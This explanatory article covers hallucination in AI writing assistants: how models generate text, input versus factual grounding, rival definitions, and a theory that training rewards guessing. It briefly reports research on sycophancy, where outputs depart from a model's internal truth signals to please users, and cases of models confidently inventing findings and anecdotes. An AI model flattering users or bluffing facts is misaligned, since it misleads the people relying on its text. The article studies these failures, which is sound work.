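# Hallucination in AI writing assistants: what counts as one, and why it undermines academic and professional use

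## How writing assistants produce text, and what it means for text to be grounded

An AI writing assistant is a program that drafts, rewrites or summarizes text on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, and people use them for literature reviews, legal briefs, consultants' reports and ordinary email. Sometimes an assistant states as fact something that neither the material supplied to it nor the facts support, which is usually called *hallucination*. A hallucinated sentence reads like the sentences around it, and an invented journal article has authors, a year and a title, like a real one. This does the most damage in academic and professional writing, where readers rely on many statements and references that they never check. It is easier to judge such text if you know how an assistant produces a sentence and when, if ever, it uses a source.

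### Writing one token at a time

Every assistant is built around a language model. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define this as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. In the textbook's example, the model is given "so long and thanks for" and returns a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

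To turn predictions into writing, the program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the most probable next word is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special marker that ends the response. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick a word other than the most probable one.

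Writing assistants produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers takes 27. An unusual surname can also take several tokens, and the assistant selects each one separately.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers have the model predict each token in turn across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each miss, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, which can run to trillions) to make the right token more probable next time. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to produce the kind of response that people prefer. The model also picks up facts during training. If it reliably continues "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" with "Virginia Woolf", it has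 in effect stored that fact, but as a pattern across its parameters, with no record of the pages it came from. No step in the process that generates text compares a finished sentence with a source.

### The prompt and the context window

The text that a user types is the prompt. The assistant's maker puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions on role and tone. Claude's runs to thousands of tokens. The model produces its answer by continuing the combined text. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because such answers tend to follow such questions in the training text.

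Apart from its parameters, a model has only its context window to work with. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of Claude's technical documentation, defines this as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to a working memory. The system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded documents and search results all take up space in it. Claude's current models can hold a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages, based on the estimate in Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

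A model may use text poorly even when that text is in its context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills up. Chat applications can also drop the oldest text when a conversation outgrows the window, and some systems replace the earlier parts with a summary. A PDF that a user uploaded at the start of a long session may be gone or reduced to a summary by the time the user asks for a quotation from it.

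### Where a source enters, or fails to

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant for one sentence, with a reference, on whether translation programs ever make things up. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that translation systems built from neural networks can produce output "completely untethered from the source material". The assistant could arrive at that finding and its reference from memory alone, from documents the researcher supplies, or with the help of a search.

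When an assistant works from memory, its window contains only the system prompt and the question. The model generates a sentence and then uses the same procedure to generate the surnames, year and title in the reference. If the training text mentioned the paper often, the right tokens may well be the most probable ones, and the reference comes out correct. If the paper was rare in the training text, other surnames from the field and other likely title words compete with the right ones. The result can be a real title with a wrong coauthor, or a paper that nobody wrote. Even when the reference is right, the model consulted no source while writing it, and the researcher has to look it up to know that it is right. The tone doesn't help the researcher judge because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, models often give a very wrong answer with complete certainty.

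Now suppose the researcher uploads the paper first. Its text goes into the context window, which makes the tokens that match its names, title and finding far more probable. The output can still misstate the paper, because the model draws on its parameters as well as the window and still generates text token by token. For example, the abstract reports that "many common variations" of the design are susceptible, but an assistant might write that all translation systems are. If the researcher then asks for a second reference on the same point and the upload contains none, the model relies on its parameters, with no indication in the text that the source has changed.

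The third way is retrieval, in which software finds the documents and places them in the window before the model writes. The basic procedure, known as retrieval-augmented generation, has three steps:

1. A search program takes the question and returns the most relevant passages from some collection, which may be a company's files or the whole web.
2. The system builds a prompt out of those passages and the question, with an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question".
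3. The model generates an answer from that prompt.

In the first step, "relevant" means similar to the query. A classic search program counts the words in each document, gives more weight to words that few documents contain, and scores the document by how closely its weighted counts match those of the query. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the query "sweet love" gives the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" a score of 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" a score of 0.078. Newer search programs compare numerical representations of meaning instead of word counts, but they also use similarity to the query to estimate relevance. Neither kind of score measures whether a document is true. For the researcher's question, a search might return the 2018 paper or a blog post that gets it slightly wrong, and the sentence will be based on whatever the search returned.

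Many current assistants also act as search agents. An agent is a language model whose output can include commands to other programs, such as a search engine. The system runs the command, adds the result to the context window, and lets the model continue. The textbook reproduces a run in which the agent was asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed for. The agent searched for the remote and found that the program was Front Row. It then searched for "Front Row" and got only a list of similar titles, so it picked "Front Row (software)" from the list and found that the keyboard's function keys can also control the program.

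Commercial products repeat this loop over many steps. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a tool that lets a user describe a request and restrict the search to chosen websites or files. ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit, then runs the searches and delivers a structured report with citations or source links. Google's *Deep Research preview*, from April 2026, also offers multi-step investigations that end in cited reports. An agent could find the 2018 paper, open it, follow it to later work and cite all of it. But in systems where the model triggers the searches, it can also write a sentence from memory without searching.

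According to Jurafsky and Martin, the simplest way to get citations is to instruct the model in the prompt to use only the search results and to cite them for every factual claim. In such a system, the model generates the citation number after a sentence as it does any other token. The number can refer to a real page in the context window that does not support the sentence.

OpenAI says its links are there so that users can verify the information. A scholar who cites a work also assures readers that it exists, that the details given are enough to find it, that the scholar has consulted it, and that it supports the statement it accompanies. A lawyer who cites a case in a brief assures the judge that a court decided it and that the decision bears on the point. In a report by a consultant or a government department, citations let the client or the public trace a figure back to whoever produced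 it. Readers mostly take these assurances on trust, because checking every one would mean redoing the author's work. An assistant can supply a perfectly formatted citation without anyone having read a source, and whoever signs the document is then vouching for reading that nobody did.

### Grounded in the input, grounded in fact

A claim is *grounded* if someone can trace it to a source that supports it. That source may be in either of two places. A claim is grounded in the input if the material that the model received supports it: the uploaded paper, the retrieved page, the user's own notes. It is grounded in fact if a source in the world supports it, whatever the input contained. (Linguists also use "grounding" for the signals by which people in conversation confirm that they have understood each other, which is a separate matter.)

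In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, a review of research on programs that generate text, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction. They define *faithfulness* as the output's agreement with the input and *factuality* as its agreement with the facts. They note that some researchers treat the input as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction.

The distinction between grounded and true is worth keeping because a claim can be one without being the other. In one of the survey's examples, a news text reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have started. The machine's summary states that China has already started clinical trials. The text never mentions China, so the claim is not grounded in the input. It might still be true, and a reader could check other sources to find out.

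Text can also be faithful to its source and still be false. In the survey chapter *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) credits machine translation researchers with the first use of the term "hallucination", but computer scientists had already been using it for decades. An assistant that repeated this claim in a summary would be faithful to the chapter but would spread its mistake. Giving an assistant documents, or letting it search for them, makes it possible to ground its text in them, but doesn't ensure that the documents are correct.

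When an assistant writes from memory, the request is essentially its only input, so readers can check only whether the text is grounded in fact. A sentence written this way may be well grounded, but someone has to find the source to confirm it.

### How the word "hallucination" changed

Pearson's (2024) essay *Why "Hallucination"?* traces the word to a 1982 Cambridge thesis, Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*. Tait used the phrase "the hallucination of matches" for a fault in FRUMP, an earlier text-reading program that in effect found in a text whatever fitted its stored expectations, regardless of what was written there. Tait's complaint about the fault still applies. The program gave no sign of being in difficulty, and Tait thought it would probably be better for it to produce no analysis at all.

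In computer vision, the word took on a more positive meaning. Pearson describes a 1985 thesis by Eric Mjolsness on cleaning up fingerprint images, which used "hallucination" for a useful stage that produced clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used it for a method of enlarging the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their program had learned what faces generally look like, and it filled in 16 to 64 times as many pixels as the original image held. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and producing them was the purpose of the method. Later work on images also used the word for errors, such as detecting an object that is not in the picture.

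The unfavourable sense prevailed in work on text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described in a blog post models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues applied the word to translations that strayed from the source text. In 2022 Ji and colleagues surveyed its use across summarization, dialogue, question answering and translation. They reported that the most inclusive and standard definition was content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. That definition suits translation and summarization, where the output can always be compared with an original.

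OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of its users asked questions without supplying a source text. The natural comparison for the answers was therefore with the facts. In January 2023 the *New York Times* explained the word "hallucination" to general readers. Its example, according to the English usage column Grammarphobia (2023), was a chatbot that might tell you Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk. Brunello writes that with so many new users, "hallucination" came to refer to different phenomena depending on who was using it. Textbook usage has also changed. Jurafsky and Martin now define the verb as generating text that is factually incorrect, especially by inventing people or facts that do not exist, and they do not mention an input.

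## Deciding whether an output is a hallucination

Researchers agree that a hallucination is output that fails to match some reference, but they disagree about which reference to use. Some compare the output with the document the model was given, some with the facts, and some with the text the model learned from. As a result, the same sentence may count as a hallucination in one study and as a correct answer in another.

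### Comparing the output with its source

Most later definitions build on research into automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document it summarizes. Paraphrases don't count, and neither does anything a reader can infer from the document. They divided hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which misrepresent names or ideas taken from the document, and *extrinsic* ones, which add material the document does not contain.

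One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One program's summary called the Labour candidate, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't say he had been mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another program gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article, so that error is extrinsic. A third added that the election would take place in 2016. The year was right, but this is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not give it.

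The journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary had also added "2016", so by this definition the journalist hallucinated as well. Maynez and colleagues call such additions *factual hallucinations* and accept them where they improve a summary. They point out that people often summarize this way, as when a sports reporter draws on knowledge of the game. But when trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations turned out to be false. The programs that wrote those summaries were far weaker than current assistants, so the figure no longer applies, but it is still sensible to distrust an unexplained addition until someone has checked it.

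Ji and colleagues kept the two terms in their 2022 survey but changed the test. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source. In one of their examples, a news text dates the US regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. A hallucination is extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it, like the sentence about Chinese vaccine trials in their other example. By this test, "former London mayor" would probably become extrinsic, since the article does not establish whether Khan had ever held the office.

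Ji and colleagues treat hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to the input, so an accurate output can still be a hallucination. For example, if a model reproduces a real person's phone number that it memorized in training, they call that a hallucination because the number was not in the input.

### Comparing the output with the facts

Many requests to an assistant come with no source text, so Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed two broad categories of hallucination in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One, *factuality hallucinations*, covers outputs that conflict with the facts or cannot be verified against them. A model might state that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, or that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The category also includes overclaims, such as the statement that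 the tower is widely recognized as the start of green architecture.

*Faithfulness hallucinations* depart from the user's input or the rest of the output. In one example, the supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in mountain ranges. In another, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?", but the model answers in English that it is Paris. In a third, the model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

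These categories cover nearly every way a response can go wrong, which makes them less useful to someone checking a draft. The checker needs a reference work to identify an invented animal, but only has to reread the request to identify a misread instruction. The equation example shows how broadly the word is used. In its running text, the survey gives the model's wrong answer as x = 4, which is the right answer, and it would be odd to call that human slip a hallucination.

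In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations more briefly as "plausible falsehoods". Hallucinations are one of several kinds of error, which also include misspellings. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when the birthday falls. They attribute such guesses to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The definition also covers mistakes that look less like invention. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, which they class as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt.

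### Comparing the output with the training data

In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to treating hallucination and factual error as the same thing. They argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial. They would judge hallucination only against the model's input and training data.

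They illustrate the difference with questions about the Olympics:

- A model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked for the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, 2021. By late 2024 this is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination.
- A user supplies a document which states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. This is true, and it is a hallucination, because it contradicts the input.
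- A model answers that the latest Games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is both false and a hallucination.

The distinction helps developers because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, even without new information. Fixing errors caused by outdated information requires newer documents.

The definition is hard for a reader with a draft to apply, because nobody outside the company can look through a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the major models have trained on Wikipedia, and by making up a subject when they need one that is certain to be missing from the training data.

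*HalluLens* also changes the boundary between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination. It uses "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the training data, and counts content that the input does not support as "intrinsic". A reported rate of extrinsic hallucination can therefore measure different things in a paper that follows the 2022 survey and one that follows *HalluLens*.

### Where the definitions conflict

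A true statement that the source does not contain, like the journalist's "2016", is a hallucination for Maynez and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues, but not if a hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood. Which definition is right depends on the task. A correct extra date does no harm in the background section of a report, but it is a serious fault in a summary of what a witness said, because readers will believe that the witness said it.

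Definitions differ on whether a false statement copied from a bad source is a hallucination. The definitions from summarization research don't count it, because the output is faithful to its source. Huang and colleagues do, because it conflicts with the facts. They also count popular errors that a model has absorbed in training, such as the belief that Edison invented the light bulb. Bang and colleagues exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues note that many researchers define hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. That definition would exclude a copied error, but Kalai and colleagues' own wording would include it.

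A third conflict concerns facts that have changed since training. *HalluLens* does not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, but Huang and colleagues discuss outdated answers as one way that hallucinations arise. The Tokyo answer would also count as a hallucination if the only test were whether it is true.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that all of these are versions of a single definition with different settings. Their opening example is a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarization might call this a hallucination, and a researcher on factual questions might not. To settle such a case, Liu and colleagues say, one has to specify three things:

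- the *reference world*, which fixes what counts as true
- the *view*, or the part of that world which the model can see
- the *conflict policy*, which determines which source wins when two disagree

With these in place, each claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In their notation, an output *y* written in response to an input *x* hallucinates if and only if

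∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) such that *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false,

where *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in the output, *W* the reference world, *P* the conflict policy, and *T* the function that gives each claim its status. The definition works best in small artificial worlds. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark based on it, uses settings such as chess, where a program can compute whether a claim about the board is true.

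This definition does not count an unknown claim as a hallucination. For example, a model might say that Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues, who give this example, mark the population as unknown, whereas Ji and colleagues, in the 2022 survey, would classify any claim that the source cannot confirm as an extrinsic hallucination.

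The framework requires people to state assumptions that they usually leave out, but leaves the choice of assumptions to them. Liu and colleagues concede that conflict policies may be subjective when sources disagree. They are also inconsistent about bluffing. They want "hallucination" to cover only cases where a model's internal picture of the world is wrong, not cases where training has led it to sound confident despite its uncertainty. But their formula refers only to the output and the reference world, so a birthday the model bluffed would still count as a hallucination, like any other false claim. Readers couldn't apply the exclusion anyway, because they see only the output.

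### Errors that need other names

People who write with an assistant, or check what others have written with one, can combine two of these comparisons and define a hallucination as output presented as fact that neither the input nor established fact supports. The journalist's "2016" is not a hallucination because it is true. An error copied from an uploaded report is not one either, because the user can trace it, although somebody still has to correct it. The Parisian tiger is a hallucination because it has neither kind of support. Several other faults resemble hallucination but need a different fix.

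**Slips of arithmetic and reasoning** start from correct facts but reach a false result, as when an assistant solves 2x = 8 incorrectly. Most researchers would count the false result as a hallucination, but the checker has to redo the calculation because looking for a source won't help.

A statement based on **outdated knowledge** once matched the established facts, so an old source will still appear to confirm it. The checker needs a recent source, and the statement may only need a date ("as of 2023").

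A summary can mislead by omission even when the source fully supports every sentence in it. For example, a summary of a clinical trial might leave out that only 12 people took part. The definitions above cover only faults in what the model wrote, so they miss omissions. To find one, a reader has to check the source for information missing from the summary.

An assistant that misreads its instructions can still produce a true statement. For example, a user might ask for a translation and get the reply "The capital of France is Paris." Huang and colleagues class this as a hallucination, even though the sentence is fully supported.

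**Opinion.** Brunello illustrates extrinsic hallucination with a source that lists apple colours and a response that all apples are delicious. No source could confirm that, because it is a matter of taste. An opinion becomes a factual claim when the model attributes it to somebody ("critics consider the book a failure"), and then it needs a source.

A teacher who asks for an imaginary patient for a class exercise should get one. The invention does harm only if someone later passes the patient off as real.

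**Deliberate deception.** A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it. Huang and colleagues review research that found signals inside models that track whether a statement is true, and cases where the output departs from those signals to please the user. The tendency to flatter or agree with users is called *sycophancy*. A reader can't tell from the text whether sycophancy affected a given sentence, but doesn't need to know that to reject an unsupported one.

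Reference errors need more specific terms because so much academic and legal writing depends on references. A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist. A *corrupted reference* cites a real work with wrong details, such as an invented coauthor or an identifier that leads to a different paper. A *misattributed claim* credits a real source with something it does not state or support. A corrupted reference can be hard to tell from a fabricated one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. The dissertation exists, so these references are corrupted, but a search for the titles would find nothing, just as with a fabricated reference. An *abstention* is an output that gives no answer, such as a refusal or "I don't know." It is not a hallucination, because it contains no answer that could be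 false.

### "Confabulation" and "bullshit"

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model that invents a journal article has not perceived anything. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text likewise looks as if it had a real basis. But they are comparing the patient to the reader of the text, while the word attributes the condition to the model.

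Some writers prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with an invented account. *Confabulation* (2024) gives three reasons: the word does not suggest that models have sensory experiences or are conscious, it is more considerate towards people with mental health disorders, and it carries no hint of malice. The paper also reports the objection that "confabulation" still describes software in terms borrowed from the human mind.

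The word suits text that a model writes from memory. Bang and colleagues use it for a model that describes the collection of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore. It suits a misread document less well, because a model whose summary contradicts the passage about the Nile has the passage in its context window and no gap in memory to fill.

"Bullshit" is a more serious rival to "hallucination" because it rests on a philosophical argument. In an essay first published in 1986, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that chatbots are "bullshit machines" in Frankfurt's sense because they cannot care whether what they produce is true. It calls the word "hallucination" misleading and potentially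 damaging.

*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) examines the academic version of this argument. Its supporters distinguish *hard* bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their aims, from *soft* bullshit, where the speaker has no such intention. If a model has no mental states, it cannot intend to mislead, so it cannot produce hard bullshit. But it also has no concern for the truth, so the supporters conclude that its output is at least soft bullshit.

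Fisher thinks this is broadly right but argued too quickly. Indifference may itself be a state of mind, in which case a mindless program could not be indifferent. A more serious problem is that bullshitting requires saying something, which normally takes an intention. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. To avoid both problems, Fisher leaves mental states out of the definition. *Mindless bullshitting* is producing a statement in response to a request for facts "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity".

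Under this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT told a story about a garden party in the summer of 1992, complete with a misstep and a good-natured smile. In November, ChatGPT answered the same request by saying there was no record of the incident. Other users could still get false stories, so the change may have been luck. Fisher argues that a system that checks its output against outside sources, or retrieves the statement from one, is no longer bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the statement is false.

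"Bullshit" is a poor label for errors because it describes how a system produced a statement, and a statement produced without any check may well be true. If an assistant writes from memory that Paris is the capital of France, the sentence is correct but still bullshit by Fisher's definition. Retrieval doesn't clearly exempt a statement either, because Fisher has in mind a system that passes a retrieved statement on to the user, and assistants usually rewrite what they retrieve. The term works better as a warning about text written from memory than as a label for errors.

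*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats hallucination and sycophancy as forms of bullshit, and proposes a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reports Sparrow and Flenady's argument that universities which adopt AI writing tools risk making such indifference part of the institution. By contrast, Routledge argues in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* for memorable concepts for particular failures instead of "blanket moral judgements".

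Routledge's request fits the needs of anyone checking a document. An editor who learns that a draft contains a misattributed claim knows to open the source, but one who learns only that it contains hallucinations, or bullshit, still doesn't know what to do with a particular sentence. "Hallucination" will probably survive as a general term because it is already widely used. Liu and colleagues call attempts to ban or replace it unrealistic.

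### A procedure for a single statement

Four questions are enough to classify most statements. They work best on one claim at a time, since a sentence can combine a correct name with an invented date.

1. **Does the text assert it as fact?** If it is an opinion, a story that the user asked for, or an admission of ignorance, it is not a hallucination.
2. **Does the input support it?** Find the passage, and compare the whole claim with it, including units and qualifications. In another of Brunello's examples, the source gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft) and the response gives 1,083 metres. The number is in the source, but the claim is not.
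3. **Do the facts support it?** Look for a reliable source outside the conversation. If the claim is about what a document says, that document is the relevant fact.
4. **Where did the error enter?** It may have come from a bad source, an old source, a faulty calculation or a misread request. If none of these explains it and neither the input nor the facts support the claim, it is a hallucination.

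The second and third questions both need an answer, because text can be faithful but false, or unfaithful but true. The fourth matters mostly for repairing the output, and sometimes only someone who can see the full conversation can answer it.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper that Illingworth and Kirsten Jack had published in *Climate Risk Management* in 2018. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and dated it to 2019. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory, and contained no figure of 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change.

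The summary plainly presented the 27% as a finding. Illingworth does not say whether Claude had the text of the paper in its context window. The text would not have supported the figure, and the title alone could hardly have done so. The claim that this paper proved the figure is also false, and would be false even if another study had found that poetry improves memory by 27%. No error in the paper explains the figure, the paper has not changed since 2018, and there was nothing to calculate. The 27% is therefore a hallucination, specifically a misattributed claim. The wrong year also makes this a corrupted reference.

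It is unclear from the account how the figure got there. If the paper was in the context window, the model failed to stay faithful to it. If not, the model wrote about a paper it could not consult. A search might also have returned a page about another study, whose result the model then attributed to Illingworth and Jack. The record of the conversation could show which of these happened, and a user would then know whether to upload the paper next time or to distrust summaries even of uploaded papers. Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was familiar. According to the account, the precise figure would have made the sentence look checked to anyone else.

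The definitions agree that the 27% is a hallucination, but they often disagree on simpler sentences. Suppose that a user uploads a note which reads: "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912." The second date is wrong, because Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. The user asks for a summary, and the assistant might write any of these:

- A. "Curie was born in Warsaw." (True, but not in the note.)
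- B. "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912." (False, and copied from the note.)
- C. "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911." (True, and contrary to the note.)

In a new conversation, with no note and no search, the user asks about Curie and other women in physics. The assistant might write:

- D. "Four women have won the Nobel Prize in Physics." (True until October 2023, when a fifth won it.)
- E. "Curie discovered radioactivity." (A common mistake. Henri Becquerel discovered it.)
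- F. "Curie won a first Nobel Prize in 1903 and a second in 1911, six years later." (The gap is eight years.)

The table applies each definition as originally worded. In the 2022 survey's column, it uses general knowledge as the source for sentences written without a note. Ji and colleagues report that question-answering researchers do the same. The table also assumes that the model's training data end before October 2023 and contain the common mistake about radioactivity.

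| Sentence | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues | The four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Born in Warsaw | Yes, extrinsic | Arguably | Unclear | No | True addition |
| B. 1912, as in the note | No | Yes | No | Yes | Error in the source |
| C. 1911, against the note | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Yes | No | True, but unfaithful |
| D. Four women | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Outdated |
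| E. Discovered radioactivity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| F. Six years later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Calculation slip |

It is unclear whether sentence A is a hallucination under *HalluLens* because two of its rules conflict. The input does not support the sentence, but the training data surely do. Sentence C shows why the request matters. If the user wants to know about Curie, the assistant was right to give the correct year, although it should have pointed out the discrepancy. If the user wants to know what the note says, perhaps to find mistakes in it, the assistant has hidden its only mistake.

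Sentence E is the hardest to classify. Like sentence B, it probably repeats an error that somebody else wrote first, so one could argue that the two deserve the same label. But the user can trace sentence B's error to the note, find "1912" and correct it, while nobody can show the user which pages in the training data led to sentence E. For practical purposes, sentence E has no source, and it is also false.

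## Why models write things they have no source for

An assistant working from memory can be wrong because it has no source to check. This doesn't explain why it gives a stranger's exact birthday when it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer the most developed explanation. They argue that pretraining produces a model that makes errors on facts it had no chance to learn, and that later training and testing reward it for guessing.

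### Writing valid text and recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues mathematically compare writing with a simpler task, in which the model only has to mark statements such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" as valid or as errors. A model that writes only valid statements must already favour them over errors, so it should do well on this test. A model that does badly on the test must therefore write errors, and the researchers calculate how many.

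They divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the test comes from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of random errors. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it already gives every statement a probability. Its answer is "valid" whenever that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The result is

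err ≥ 2 × err<sub>test</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err<sub>test</sub> is the share of the test it gets wrong, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors in its writing. It may give an error a probability above the threshold, and then it will sometimes write that error. Or it may give a valid statement a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones among them have a combined probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest of that total falls on errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of failure can occur in only half of the test.

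For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is only about half a percentage point, because each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the training text contains no information about the dates and no "I don't know" answers, the model can do little better than chance on the test, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100%.

The argument depends on *δ* being small. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited its training text. But both would be poor at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining. If *δ* were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions, so training tends to keep *δ* small. The assumption of flawless training text matters less, since real training text contains falsehoods and a model can repeat those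 too.

### Facts that appear only once

To predict which requests are risky, one has to know which facts a model cannot learn. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separate *arbitrary* facts from *systematic* ones. A model can use the rules of arithmetic to work out that 572 is less than 120,523, but no rule gives a person's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so the model has to have seen those facts.

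Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 800 concern people who come up repeatedly and 200 concern people who come up exactly once. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items seen only once, here 20%. About one in five further birthday statements would therefore concern someone whose birthday is not in the training text. The model has no source for those dates, and a guess is almost always wrong, so Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen only once, called *singletons*, are used to estimate how much is missing, and the model may well get some of the singletons themselves right.

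The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. With probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where sr is the singleton rate, |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the corrections come to 2 percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18% for a calibrated model. With only a million statements the guaranteed floor drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

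The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The last assumption often fails. A user who asks only about Einstein will see far fewer errors than the theorem predicts, and a local historian who asks about obscure town councillors will see far more.

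Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models make more errors when more of their training facts appear only once. They trained very simple language models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The models also became less well calibrated, which according to the theory lowers the minimum hallucination rate. When Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about familiar facts, hallucination fell by up to 40%. Both results fit the theory. But Miao and Kearns controlled how often each fact appeared, whereas nobody outside an AI company can count the facts that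 appear only once in a commercial model's training text, so a user can guess which of two facts is rarer but can't calculate an error rate for either.

### Why references go wrong

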